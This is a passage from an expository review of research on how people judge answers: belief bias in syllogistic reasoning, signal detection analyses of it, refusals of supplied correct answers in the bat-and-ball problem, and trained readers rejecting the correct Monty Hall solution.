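Morley, Evans and Handley (2004), in *Belief bias and figural bias in syllogistic reasoning*, also studied both tasks. They found belief bias in two experiments on judging conclusions and none in two experiments on producing them. They found figural bias, a tendency for the order of information in the premises to influence the answer, only in producing. For instance, given premises that lead from A to B and from B to C, people tend to write a conclusion that leads from A to C.

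The study was designed to show what guides people's reasoning. Belief bias suggests that people start from the conclusion and work backwards, while figural bias suggests that they start from the premises and work forwards. These results suggest that giving people a conclusion lets belief influence their reasoning in a way that asking them to produce one does not.

The strength of the beliefs may account for some of the disagreement with Markovits and Nantel. In her doctoral thesis, *An Investigation into Belief Biases in Reasoning*, Barston (1986) found strong belief bias in three judging experiments but none in two producing experiments with similar content. She suggested that people show the bias when producing conclusions only if the beliefs are more salient. Markovits and Nantel used obviously false conclusions, such as "cats are not animals." The unbelievable conclusions in the 1983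 experiments were much milder, with an average rating only about one point below the middle of a seven-point scale. Mild doubt may be enough to sway someone judging a conclusion but not to stop someone from producing it.

The arguments also differ in how many conclusions seem possible. When the premises are about flowers, petals and roses, "roses are flowers" is so obvious that nearly everyone who looks for a conclusion will consider it. Premises about "some" and "no" members of a category leave more possibilities open, and people may never think of the conclusion their beliefs would favour.

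The measured bias also depends on how answers are scored. On their harder valid form, Markovits and Nantel found that belief-laden content raised the share of answers with no definite conclusion from 32% to 46%, while hardly anyone wrote the believable opposite. They counted the answers with no definite conclusion as errors in line with belief. If they had counted only believable conclusions, they would have found almost no bias on those problems.

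Judging and producing may also depend on partly different processes. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) compared the arguments that people find hard to judge with earlier rankings of how hard it is to produce a conclusion from the same premises. Two valid forms that were hard to judge were also among the hardest to produce, ranking 55th and 61st out of 64. But two invalid forms that were hard to judge were fairly easy to produce, ranking 22nd and 15th. Someone's success at finding answers may therefore not reliably predict which answers they will misjudge.

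### Do people check only what they disbelieve?

In the 1983 experiments, belief affected acceptance more for invalid arguments than for valid ones. In the first experiment, a believable conclusion raised acceptance by 46 percentage points when the argument was valid and by 84 when it was invalid. Evans and colleagues offered several explanations, the best known of which is now called selective scrutiny. On this account, people accept a believable conclusion without checking the logic, which they examine only when they disbelieve the conclusion. They would then reject invalid arguments for unbelievable conclusions but accept invalid arguments for believable ones. Evans and colleagues compared this to a 1979 finding by Lord, Lepper and Ross that people take research at face value when it supports their views and criticise its methods when it does not.

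Evans and colleagues had evidence against this explanation in the same paper. They had asked some students to think aloud. If people check only what they disbelieve, many more of these students should have gone back to the premises when the conclusion was unbelievable. But the share who mentioned the conclusion and then a premise rose only from 27% for believable conclusions to 31% for unbelievable ones, while the share who mentioned only the conclusion fell from 43% to 38%. People may check more than they say aloud, but shifts this small can't explain the large effect in the acceptance rates.

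According to a rival account, misinterpreted necessity, people reason first and use belief when the reasoning is inconclusive. The premises about cigarettes neither prove nor rule out that some addictive things are not cigarettes, so a person who is unsure what "necessarily follows" means may accept the conclusion because it is true. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues (1992), in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, tested this with arguments whose premises either proved the conclusion or ruled it out. Belief no longer had a larger effect on invalid arguments than on valid ones. This counts against selective scrutiny, because people who don't check believable conclusions should accept them even when the premises rule them out.

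Barston, however, had found that lengthy instruction about logical necessity did not remove the difference. Later experiments by Newstead and colleagues favoured a third explanation, based on mental models. On this account, people picture a situation in which the premises are true and stop if a believable conclusion fits it. If the conclusion is unbelievable, they go on to look for other situations in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails.

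Selective processing, a later account with a similar idea, proposes that people look for evidence supporting a conclusion they believe and evidence against one they don't. A valid argument has no counterexample, so the direction of the search makes little difference, but an invalid argument often has one that only someone who doubts the conclusion will look for. *Effects of belief and logic on syllogistic reasoning* (Ball, Phillips and colleagues, 2006) found support for this account in eye movements, and *When logic and belief collide* (Stupple, Ball and colleagues, 2011) found support in response times.

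These accounts imply different remedies. If graders skip the check when they like the answer, requiring them to check every step should help. If they do check but stop at the first situation that fits, they need a reason to keep looking, such as an instruction to search for a counterexample.

Drawing attention to the conclusion does not seem to make people rely more on whether they believe it. Lambell and colleagues showed some of their 80 students the conclusion before the premises, sometimes with a three-second delay. Overall, students accepted 72% of believable conclusions and 44% of unbelievable ones, and the order did not change the influence of belief. In one condition, though, seeing the conclusion first made students worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

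### Lower sensitivity or a lower standard?

Most of these accounts predict that people distinguish valid from invalid arguments better when the conclusion is unbelievable, which in signal detection theory means higher sensitivity (d′). For nearly three decades, most researchers tested this by subtracting percentages. In 2010 Dube, Rotello and Heit argued that subtraction can make a difference in response bias look like a difference in sensitivity.

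*The neural correlates of belief bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014) gives the figures from one of the 2010 experiments, from which d′ and c can be calculated.

| Conclusion | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Difference | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 86% | 61% | 25 points | 0.80 | −0.68 |
| Unbelievable | 68% | 32% | 36 points | 0.94 | 0.00 |

When accuracy is scored by subtraction, people seem far better at judging unbelievable conclusions than believable ones. The gap in sensitivity (d′) is much smaller. The large difference is in the response criterion (c), which shows a strong tendency to accept believable conclusions.

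Dube, Rotello and Heit also asked people how confident they were, which shows what each person would have accepted under a stricter or more lenient standard. Plotting valid arguments accepted against invalid arguments accepted at each level of confidence gives a curve rather than a single pair of percentages. Better sensitivity raises the curve, whereas changing only the standard moves a judge along it. The results for believable and unbelievable conclusions fell on a single curve, so the researchers concluded that belief had changed the standard but not sensitivity.

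In another of their experiments, the researchers used arguments whose content was neither believable nor unbelievable. They told one group that 85% of the arguments were valid and another that 15% were, although half were valid for both groups. This difference in expectation alone produced a pattern much like belief bias.

The original 1983 figures fit this account less well. In the first experiment, d′ was 0 for believable conclusions and 1.30 for unbelievable ones, and the other two experiments show a gap in the same direction. But each student in the first experiment judged only one argument of each kind, so d′ has to be calculated by pooling different people's answers. Trippas and colleagues show how pooling can mislead. Two judges who each have a d′ of 1, one strict and one lenient, have a d′ of only 0.76 when their answers are pooled.

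To avoid this problem, Trippas and colleagues analysed 22 studies with 993 participants, using a model that allowed for differences between people, arguments and studies. Average sensitivity was 0.62 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.78) for believable conclusions and 0.67 (0.52 to 0.83) for unbelievable ones. The data made a difference of practically zero (at most 0.01 either way) about seven times as credible as before, so on average belief bias is a response bias.

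However, an average can hide opposite effects. Trippas and colleagues also had Cognitive Reflection Test scores for 182 people in one of the studies. The test has three short questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. The 111 people who got at least one right had a d′ of 0.91 for believable conclusions and 1.38 for unbelievable ones. For the 71 who got none right, the values were 0.55 and 0.49. So the more reflective group distinguished valid from invalid arguments better when it disbelieved the conclusion, as selective scrutiny and mental models both predict. If expert graders resemble that group, they will be most likely to miss bad arguments for conclusions they already hold.

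We can't tell from a shift in the response criterion (c) alone whether people require less evidence for a conclusion they already believe, or whether every argument for that conclusion seems stronger to them. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) compared these explanations in *Belief bias is response bias* and favoured the first.

Recent work on language models has brought back an older measure of belief bias, which compares accuracy when belief and logic agree with accuracy when they conflict. Rotello and Heit show that with equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments, this measure reduces to a difference in acceptance rates. With B for believable conclusions and U for unbelievable ones, and with H and F for the proportions of valid and invalid arguments accepted,

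accuracy when they agree − accuracy when they conflict = (H_B + F_B)/2 − (H_U + F_U)/2

For the figures in the table above, both sides come to 23.5 percentage points.

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for 14 language models that judged 160 syllogisms. Twelve did better when belief and logic agreed. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points, but it was under 2 points in the best models and reached 46.9 in a weaker one. These results show that the weaker models accept believable conclusions more readily, but not whether they are also worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusion is believable.

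### Believing the answer and distrusting the method

Belief bias concerns an argument's conclusion, while a mental set concerns the method used to reach it, and a judge can easily believe the conclusion but distrust the method. The students who rated solutions to the aircraft-fuel problem liked the quick sum least. Belief about the answer can't explain this, since all three methods gave the same answer.

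Belief bias and a mental set can favour opposite judgments. If an unfamiliar derivation ends in an answer the grader already knows is right, belief bias would lead the grader to accept the derivation, perhaps too easily, while a mental set might lead the grader to reject it. If a familiar derivation ends in a surprising answer, belief bias favours rejection and a mental set favours acceptance. Evidence of belief bias therefore does not show that graders reject unfamiliar methods, and in some cases it is a reason to expect graders to accept them.

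Relying on the conclusion is also more reasonable in grading than in these experiments. Valid reasoning from true premises never leads to a false conclusion, so a grader who knows the answer is wrong also knows there is a mistake somewhere. The experiments block this inference by telling people to assume the premises are true. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues, in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, question the sharp contrast between logic and belief more generally, arguing that probabilistic theories of reasoning do not need it. An unfamiliar method is much weaker evidence of a mistake than a wrong answer is, because many correct methods are unfamiliar.

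The form of an argument can change how believable its conclusion seems. In *When fast logic meets slow belief*, Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2016) asked 45 students to judge some conclusions by logic and others only by what they knew of the world. On the simplest arguments, the students judged believability correctly 93% of the time when logic agreed with belief and 63% when it did not. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* (2025) reported that arguments that merely resemble logical ones have a similar influence. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that arguments written by language models for or against an answer influenced how plausible people rated it.

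A method that looks right can therefore make its answer more believable, and one that looks odd might make it less so. But these studies varied the logic, the surface form or the side the argument supported. None had people practice one method and then judge another.

Selective scrutiny is the part of this research that applies most naturally to grading, because a grader could scrutinise whatever seems doubtful, whether the answer or the method. This would have some benefit, since a grader who checks unfamiliar methods closely should catch more of the errors in them. The errors they miss should be in work that looks familiar.

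Figural bias may resemble a mental set more closely than belief bias does, because it concerns how people get from the premises to a conclusion, not whether the conclusion is true. Morley and colleagues found it when people produced conclusions but not when they judged them, which fits the view that supplying an answer removes the influence of habit. However, premise order is not a practised method, and a syllogism has only two premises. Someone checking a long derivation has to follow steps that another person chose, and habit has more chances to interfere.

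## The bat-and-ball problem: a correct answer supplied and still refused

The bat-and-ball problem is one of the three questions in the Cognitive Reflection Test. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The task is to work out the price of the ball. Most people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Checking a syllogism can require searching for a counterexample, and people may give up too soon. Checking an answer to this problem requires no such search.

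If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00. Together they cost 2x + 1.00 = 1.10, so x = 0.05. Someone who can't do the algebra can still check an answer with one addition and one subtraction.

| Ball | Bat | Total (should be $1.10) | Difference (should be $1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $1.05 | $1.10 | $1.00 |
| 10 cents | $1.00 | $1.10 | $0.90 |

Nearly every adult can do both sums and so can check an answer conclusively. Drossbucket's *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018) quotes an early explanation of the error by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, who thought that 10 cents comes to mind because $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents.

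### From a warning to the answer itself

In 2023 Frederick, who introduced the Cognitive Reflection Test, and Andrew Meyer published 59 studies, most of them about this problem, with 72,310 participants in total. *Now here's a tour de force for ya*, a post on a statistics blog, reprints their abstract, and *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023), by an economist, quotes their findings at length. Meyer and Frederick gave people more and more help. In the last two versions below, the total was $110 and the difference $100, so the tempting answer was $10 and the correct one $5.

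| Help given | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A warning to be careful or to check | 3,219 | Between 9 points worse and 17 points better |
| "10 cents is not the answer" | 7,766 | 16 to 23 points better |
| "Consider whether the answer could be $5" | 2,002 | 31% correct |
| "The answer is $5", with a request to enter 5 | 1,001 | 77% correct |

The simplest warning, that many people get the problem wrong, raised the share of correct answers from 13% to 23%. Warnings can make people spend more time without making them much more accurate. A commenter in *A Bat and Ball made me Sad*, an online discussion of the paper, gives figures for a warning to check their answer. On Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, the average time rose from 22 seconds to 33, but correct answers fell from 34% to 25%. In another sample, the time rose from 21 seconds to 37 and correct answers from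 43% to 52%.

Telling people that 10 cents was wrong helped more, but many still failed. Meyer and Frederick used this hint to divide people into three groups. The "reflective" solve the problem at the first attempt, the "careless" answer 10 but change to 5 after the hint, and the "hopeless" don't reach 5 even then. Byrd says in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that nearly a majority of online participants stuck to their error after the hint. But the hint only rules out a wrong answer, and people still have to find the right one, so someone who fails after the hint may be able to recognise 5 cents as correct.

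The same limit applies to an experiment on feedback. In *You're wrong!*, Janssen, Raoelison and de Neys (2020) gave people 15 versions of the problem and 15 control versions, in three blocks. During the middle block, they told half of the people whether their answers were right. In both of their studies, this feedback had no significant average effect beyond that of seeing the problem repeatedly. A few people did improve consistently. Even before the feedback, the standard problems had slowed these people down more than they slowed the others, as if they had half noticed that something was wrong. They also thought for longer after hearing they had made a mistake. That analysis was exploratory, though a poster by Raoelison, Janssen and de Neys (2019) had already suggested that feedback might work better for people who detect the conflict.

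Meyer and Frederick asked people to consider $5, which is the correct answer and easy to check. Sixty-nine per cent still gave a different answer, and most people continued to answer $10, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless*. This may be false rejection on a large scale.

Some of the improvement had little to do with the number 5. In the online discussion, a commenter writing as one of the paper's authors says that asking people to consider 10 raised correct answers from 13% to 19%. If the same 13% is the right baseline for the $5 version, about a third of its 18-point gain came from the instruction to consider an answer, whatever the answer was. We can't tell how well people distinguish a correct suggestion from an incorrect one without also asking them to consider a wrong answer that doesn't tempt them, such as $7.

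### Why someone might not enter 5

Surprisingly, 23% of respondents got the problem wrong after reading that the answer was $5. Many commenters attribute this to inattention. Meyer and Frederick ran this version and the "consider" version on Google Consumer Surveys, which shows questions to people who are trying to reach other content on a website. These people want to get past the question and face no penalty for a wrong answer.

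The commenter who writes as an author replies that 80% of the wrong entries were "10", which comes to about 18% of all respondents. People typing at random would not agree so often, and subtracting 100 from 110 is more work than copying a single digit. This rules out random typing but not skimming. Someone who read as far as "How much does the ball cost?" and skipped the next two lines would enter 10 without seeing the 5. That person hasn't rejected a supplied answer, so 23% is better read as an upper limit on the share who did.

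A related complaint, raised on Marginal Revolution, is the lack of financial incentives. According to the same commenter, small payments have almost no effect on the ordinary problem, but offering students in Nairobi a month's salary raised the share of correct answers by 13 percentage points. Another commenter cites an experiment with 22 Yale undergraduates who had made the common error. Sixteen of them preferred $2 if their answer was correct to $1 for certain, which makes sense only if they thought their answer was more likely right than wrong. None of these experiments combined payment with a supplied answer.

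People may also distrust the help. Tests don't normally give away their answers, so someone who reads "The answer is $5" may suspect a trap and work the problem out instead. The commenter who writes as an author concedes that payment could increase this suspicion. Distrust is a good reason not to copy the answer blindly, but it doesn't explain why people fail to check it. A suspicious person could have confirmed the answer by checking that $105 and $5 add up to $110 and differ by $100.

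People who check the supplied answer carefully and add correctly could still reject it if they have misread the problem. A commenter on the statistics blog guesses that some people stop at "the bat costs $1.00" and miss the words "more than the ball". Under that reading, the supplied answer fails the check, since a $100 bat and a $5 ball cost $105, not $110. If this happens, telling graders to check more will not help, because they will check against the wrong problem. Meyer and Frederick similarly suggest that an early misinterpretation may get in the way of the correct interpretation.

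Their main explanation is that people check only roughly. Let T be the total and D the stated difference. The tempting answer for the ball is T − D, twice the correct answer of (T − D)/2. It leaves D for the bat, so the prices differ by D − (T − D), which is T − D less than the stated difference. With the usual numbers the shortfall is 10 cents, and 90 cents may seem close enough to a dollar. If the bat instead cost 60 cents more than the ball, the tempting answer would be 50 cents for the ball and 60 for the bat, a difference of only 10 cents, which is plainly too small.

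Meyer and Frederick found that as the stated difference got smaller, people slowed down and correct answers rose from 14% to 57%. Rough checking predicts this, but misreading alone does not, because someone who thought the bat cost 60 cents would accept a 50-cent ball. Rough checking may also explain why the supplied answer has so little effect. Both 5 and 10 pass a rough check, so a person who already has 10 in mind sees no reason to switch. The problem would then be low sensitivity to the difference between right and wrong answers, rather than a strict standard for accepting one.

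The online results can't distinguish between these explanations, and many of the wrong entries probably came from people who were just skimming. Experiments in which people answer, read another person's reasoning and then answer again give better evidence of refusal.

### The check written out

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave 42 students in Paris the three questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test. After answering each question and explaining the answer aloud, each student read an argument from a participant in an earlier session and could then change their answer. The researchers picked the argument at random from four, two for the correct answer and two for the tempting one. One argument for 5 cents pointed out that a 5-cent ball and a $1.05 bat differ by $1 and cost $1.10 together, which is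 enough to verify the answer. One argument for 10 cents repeated the misreading that the bat costs $1.

The later experiments used a logic puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people say that it cannot be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

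| Experiment | Began wrong, then accepted the correct answer | Began right, then accepted the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three test questions | 18 of 40 | 0 of 35 |
| Logic puzzle, opposing argument | 65 of 166 | 0 of 19 |
| Logic puzzle, arguments for both answers | 21 of 50 | 0 of 5 |
| Logic puzzle, randomly drawn arguments | 41 of 83 | 0 of 20 |

Between 39% and 49% of the people who had been wrong accepted a correct argument. Most of them understood it, since 62 of the 65 who changed their minds in the second experiment could then justify the correct answer. But in every experiment, more than half read a short, sound argument and kept their wrong answer. Knowing that the argument came from a stranger may have made them less willing to accept it, since people sometimes reject even their own argument when they think it is somebody else's.

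The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence about false acceptance than they seem, because people who had already solved the problem knew why the tempting answer was wrong, and a grader with a mental set would not. A control experiment by Trouche and colleagues is more relevant. They changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person, which made "cannot be determined" correct, and showed people the same two arguments as before. Only one of the 26 who had answered correctly switched to "yes".

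If we treat 21 of 50 as the rate of accepting a good argument and one of 26 as the rate of accepting a bad one, d′ is about 1.6 and c about 1.0. These values are close to those of the strict judge described earlier, who rejected half of the correct work. The estimate is rough because it pools the answers of different people and the second rate depends on a single person. Still, it counts against the idea that people who cling to a tempting answer can't tell good arguments from bad.

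Confidence did not explain who refused. Among the people who were wrong in the second experiment, 42% of the more confident half changed their minds, compared with 36% of the less confident half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who thought most highly of their own reasons were more likely to give them up (46% against 30%).

### Whether a bare answer is enough

These experiments always supplied an argument along with the answer. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) separated the two in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, using the puzzle about Linda. The percentages below cover people who had first given the tempting answer.

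| Information supplied | Changed to the correct answer |
|---|---|
| 45 of 50 earlier participants gave the correct answer | 0% |
| The same, with an argument for each answer | 62% |
| 5 of 50 earlier participants gave the correct answer | 0% |
| The same, with an argument for each answer | 47% |
| The experimenters state the correct answer | 39% |
| The same, with an argument for it | 78% |

People were therefore far more likely to accept the answer when it came with an argument. Even when the experimenters told them outright what the answer was, most did not accept it until they also saw why it was correct. People who accepted the answer without an argument were also less able to explain it. Only seven of the 22 who took the experimenters' word could give a complete and correct reason, compared with 25 of the 40 who had also read an argument.

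When Claidière and colleagues showed people an incomplete argument, for instance that the answer is the same whether or not Linda is married, 22% changed to the correct answer, compared with 50% of those shown a complete argument. Of the 26 people convinced by an incomplete argument, 18 then wrote a complete one. Some people can fill in the missing steps, but many who would accept a complete argument are not convinced by an incomplete one.

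The result may not carry over to the bat-and-ball problem. People given a bare "yes" to the Linda puzzle have to think of the two cases themselves before they can check it, whereas anyone can check the answer 5 by putting it back into the bat-and-ball problem. For a problem like that, a bare answer might be enough for anyone willing to do the arithmetic.

Evidence on this point conflicts. Claidière and colleagues gave both problems to 226 first-year students in 12 groups. The students first worked alone for several minutes. Then half of the groups could discuss the problem with their neighbours, while the other half could only look at their neighbours' answers. On the bat-and-ball problem, correct answers rose sharply in the groups that could discuss it, but in the groups that could only look, they rose no faster than when the students worked alone.

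Rahwan, Krasnoshtan and colleagues (2014), in *Analytical reasoning task reveals limits of social learning in networks*, found that seeing only other people's answers could help participants answer correctly. They ran five sessions of 20 people each and paid participants for every correct response to the three test questions. Participants answered each question once alone and then four more times. In four of the sessions, they could see some or all of the others' answers, but not whether those answers were right. In three of these four sessions, correct answers increased more than they did among people who saw nobody's answers.

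Copying the most common answer would not normally produce that result on problems that most people get wrong. At least some participants must have seen an unfamiliar number and recognised that it was better than their own. Payment gave them a reason to look, and they had several trials in which to do so. But they did not get better at solving the next question, so seeing the right answer had not taught them to find one. Rahwan and colleagues ran only one session for each arrangement, so the outcome could depend on who took part.

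Face-to-face discussion seems to persuade most people who are not persuaded by a single written argument. When Trouche and colleagues had Swiss students discuss the Linda puzzle in small groups, correct answers rose from 22% to 63%. Someone had already found the answer in 11 of the analysed groups, and all 11 adopted it. The researchers excluded a twelfth such group, which reasonably objected that widowers are neither married nor unmarried.

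Group discussion can fail to spread a correct answer even when the answer is easy to check. In an experiment with French ten-year-olds, 14 of 15 groups adopted a member's correct answer to two arithmetic problems, but only 8 of 13 did so for a problem about a stamp collector who buys and sells. Adding and subtracting the payments in turn solves that problem. The most confident children often won over their group even when they were wrong.

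### A tempting answer and a practised method

Meyer and Frederick list several possible explanations of their results, including the Einstellung effect, confirmation bias and a tendency to rationalise mistakes. Byrd reports that one of their experiments suggests most people get to 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, although he would like researchers to trace people's reasoning more directly. People are used to subtracting a part from a total, so the answer may come from a well-practised procedure, which would fit the Einstellung explanation.

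The habit behind the 10-cent answer differs from Luchins's long formula in that nobody practised it during the experiment, and there was no comparison group without it. More importantly, a person can accept the short method on a two-solution problem without giving up the long one. The ball can't cost both 5 cents and 10 cents, so people who accept the supplied answer have to admit that their own is wrong. Some people may refuse it because they are defending their own answer. If so, we can learn little from those refusals about how people judge an unfamiliar method that leads to the same result as theirs.

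To separate the effect of a subtraction habit from that of defending a wrong answer, an experimenter could first give half of the participants several problems that subtraction does solve, such as finding the ball's price when the total is $1.10 and the bat costs exactly $1.00. Everyone would then see the correct answer to the original problem, 5 cents, with the check written out. If the practised group rejected it more often, the habit would explain the difference, because both groups would have the same wrong answer to defend.

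The participants in these studies were students, schoolchildren and people on survey websites, many of whom had no reliable method for such problems. None of the studies specifically recruited experts. Training should protect people from error in the bat-and-ball problem, since anyone who writes down the equation gets 5 cents and has no wrong answer to give up. It protected people much less in the Monty Hall problem, where readers with doctorates in mathematics had a method they trusted and used it to reject a correct answer.

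## The Monty Hall problem: trained readers who rejected a published correct answer

A contestant on a game show must choose one of three doors. One hides a car and the other two hide goats. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and offers a switch to door 2. Should the contestant accept? The puzzle is named after Monty Hall, who hosted the American show *Let's Make a Deal*.

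The answer depends on the host's rule. In the standard version, he always opens a door the contestant didn't pick, shows a goat and offers the switch. If both of the other doors hide goats, he chooses between them at random. Under this rule, switching wins two times in three. Most people say switching makes no difference, because two doors are left and each seems to have an even chance.

### Why switching wins two times in three

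The car is equally likely to be behind each door, and the host can choose which door to open only when the contestant has picked the door with the car.

| Car is behind | Host opens | Probability | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 | 1/6 | Loses |
| Door 1 | Door 3 | 1/6 | Loses |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | 1/3 | Wins |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | 1/3 | Wins |

The winning cases add up to 2/3. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same figure once the host has opened door 3. He opens that door half the time if the car is behind door 1, always if it is behind door 2 and never if it is behind door 3.

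P(car behind 2, given that he opens 3) = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0) = 2/3

The chance of winning by switching depends on how the host behaves. Mueser and Granberg (1999), in *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited*, give a general formula for it. When the car is equally likely to start behind any door, the chance that switching from door 1 to door 2 wins is b/(a + b), where a is the chance that the host shows a goat behind door 3 and offers the switch if the car is behind door 1, and b is the same chance if the car is behind door 2.

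| Host | a | b | Chance of winning by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the standard rule | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Opens one of the other two doors at random and happens to show a goat | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Offers a switch only if the contestant has picked the car | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Offers a switch only if the contestant has picked a goat | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### The letters to *Parade*

Marilyn vos Savant, known for a Guinness listing for the highest IQ, wrote a column in the American magazine *Parade*. She answered a reader's question about the three doors on 9 September 1990. She returned to it in three more columns, which Benedict and Thompson's *Behind Closed Doors* dates to December 1990, February 1991 and July 1991.

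She told the reader to switch. *Nation's Mathematicians Guilty of Innumeracy* (Posner, 1991) recounts her argument that the first door keeps its 1/3 chance, which leaves 2/3 for the other. She also asked readers to imagine picking one of a million doors, after which a host who always avoids the prize opens all but one of the others.

According to *Behind Monty Hall's Doors*, a front-page New York Times report (Tierney, 1991), she estimated by the following July that she had received 10,000 letters, most of them disagreeing with her. Close to 1,000 of the critical letters were signed with a PhD, and many critics wrote on the letterhead of mathematics and science departments.

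Robert Sachs, a mathematics professor at George Mason University, argued that once one door is shown to be a loser, the probability of each remaining door becomes 1/2, because there is no reason to think either more likely. Other readers gave less reasoning. One advised vos Savant to consult a standard probability textbook, and E. Ray Bobo of Georgetown asked how many irate mathematicians it would take to change her mind.

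In her December column, vos Savant printed a grid of all the possible outcomes, which showed that switching wins two times in three. Her February column included a letter from Kent Ford of Dickinson State University, who expressed shock that she still did not see her mistake after at least three mathematicians had corrected her. Posner quotes three critics with doctorates from the December column, so Ford had presumably read it. At least one critic therefore seems to have rejected the answer even though the column he had read contained the full proof.

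The letters are not a survey, however. A mathematician who agreed with the column had little reason to write, and nobody counted the readers who checked the answer and didn't write. Weiner's *Marilyn is tricked by a game show host* quotes vos Savant's own tally, in which 92% of letters from the general public and 65% of letters from universities opposed her. If training were the main cause of the error, one would expect a larger share of the university letters to oppose her. But students and people from other departments also write from universities, and the two groups may differ in what leads people to write.

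So the letters show that many trained people rejected a correct solution, but not how often trained people do so. They do count against the explanation that the critics were strict judges who wanted more proof. A strict judge would also have asked for a proof of 1/2, but these critics accepted 1/2 on a one-sentence argument. As with the bat and ball, though, they were also defending their own answer.

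### Were the critics answering a different question?

The puzzle as *Parade* printed it describes a single occasion and omits the condition that the host must open a door and offer a switch every time. Martin Gardner, who had published an equivalent puzzle about three prisoners in 1959, told Tierney that the problem was not well formed without that condition. The statistician Persi Diaconis agreed that, strictly, nobody could answer it without knowing the host's motives.

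Monty Hall found the same gap and demonstrated it to Tierney at his dining table. He offered a switch only when Tierney had picked the car. If Tierney had picked a goat, Hall opened that door at once and ended the game. Tierney lost eight rounds in a row.

Some objectors did make this point. Weiner accepted vos Savant's arithmetic and challenged only her unstated assumption that every contestant gets the offer to switch. The columnist Cecil Adams, in The Straight Dope's *On "Let's Make a Deal," you pick Door #1*, first answered 50–50 and then admitted jumping to a conclusion. Adams added that the odds would be even if the host always opened a door when the contestant was right but only half the time when the contestant was wrong.

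This defence does not fit most of the published objections. In her first answer, vos Savant described a host who always avoids the prize, which rules out one who opens doors at random. She did not rule out a host who chooses when to offer the switch, but a reader worried about that should have replied that the chance was unknown, not 1/2. Sachs did not mention the host's motives in his argument, and when he retracted it he called the episode an intense professional embarrassment. Vos Savant told Tierney that she would not have minded the objection about the host, but that her professorial critics never got far enough to raise it. She is hardly neutral, though, and she chose which letters to print.

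Mueser and Granberg tested whether stating the rule matters. They gave 328 students versions of the puzzle and looked at the first version each student answered, leaving out versions that described what the host wanted.

| What the puzzle stated about the host | Students who switched |
|---|---|
| Only what he did this time | 11% |
| The standard rule | 19% |
| That he opens any of the three doors at random | 18% |

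The differences could easily be due to chance. Spelling out the rule helped little, and students treated a host who avoids the car much like one who opens doors blindly. A minority did think about the host's motives. When the rule was left open, 30% switched if the host wanted them to win and 11% if he wanted them to lose. The students were looking for an answer, while the mathematicians were judging one, but the results still suggest that the wording doesn't explain most of the resistance.

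### Sharing the odds among the doors that are left

The critics crossed out the eliminated option and divided the probability equally among the rest. *Reasoning in the Monty Hall problem* (2003) describes experiments that varied the number of prizes and doors. People divided the number of prizes by the number of unopened doors.

Treating the remaining options as equally likely usually works. Mueser and Granberg imagine a traveller at a fork where one of three roads leads to Bath. The traveller draws one of three slips at random and learns that road 3 goes somewhere else. Roads 1 and 2 are still equally likely, so a traveller who had chosen road 1 has no reason to switch. The game show looks the same, but the host's choice of door depends on where the car is and which door the contestant picked.

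Someone with training can make this mistake using a correct formula. The probability that the car is behind door 1, given only that it is not behind door 3, is (1/3)/(2/3), or 1/2. But the host was going to show a goat wherever the car was. Scientific American's *Let's make a deal* explains that an event that was certain to happen has a probability of 1, so the calculation becomes (1/3)/1 and door 1 stays at 1/3. *What's So Hard about the Monty Hall Problem?* (Alvarado, 2024) attributes the difficulty to teaching that gives little emphasis to dependence.

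The same habit can spoil a reader's check of the answer. A list of the possible outcomes has four rows, and switching wins in two of them, so a reader who counts the rows equally will wrongly confirm that the chance of winning by switching is 1/2. Weiner warns that the rows are not equally likely, because the two in which the contestant has picked the car have a combined probability of 1/3. Unlike the check on the price of the ball, this one requires judging which cases are equally likely, and the critics misjudged that.

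Equal sharing may not be exactly the habit involved. Burns (2017), in *Equiprobability principle or "no change" principle?*, gave students a version in which doors A, B and C had the car 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. The contestant held door A, and the host opened either B or C. Students who shared the odds equally between the two unopened doors would have answered 50%, but only 14% of the 266 students did. About half answered as if the host had changed nothing, either repeating the original figure for the remaining door or keeping the original ratio between the two unopened doors. The correct chances of winning by switching were 80% when B was left and 40% when C was. In the ordinary puzzle, both habits lead to 1/2, so a letter writer who insisted on 1/2 could have had either.

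Burns and Wieth (2004), in *The collider principle in causal reasoning*, trace the error to the puzzle's causal structure, in which two independent things, the car's position and the contestant's choice, together determine which door opens. People did better in versions that recast the puzzle as a competition. Burns reports that 51% of people chose to switch in one such version, yet most still put their chance of winning at 50%. On the standard puzzle, only 2% gave the right percentage. Training in the causal principle carried over to the standard version.

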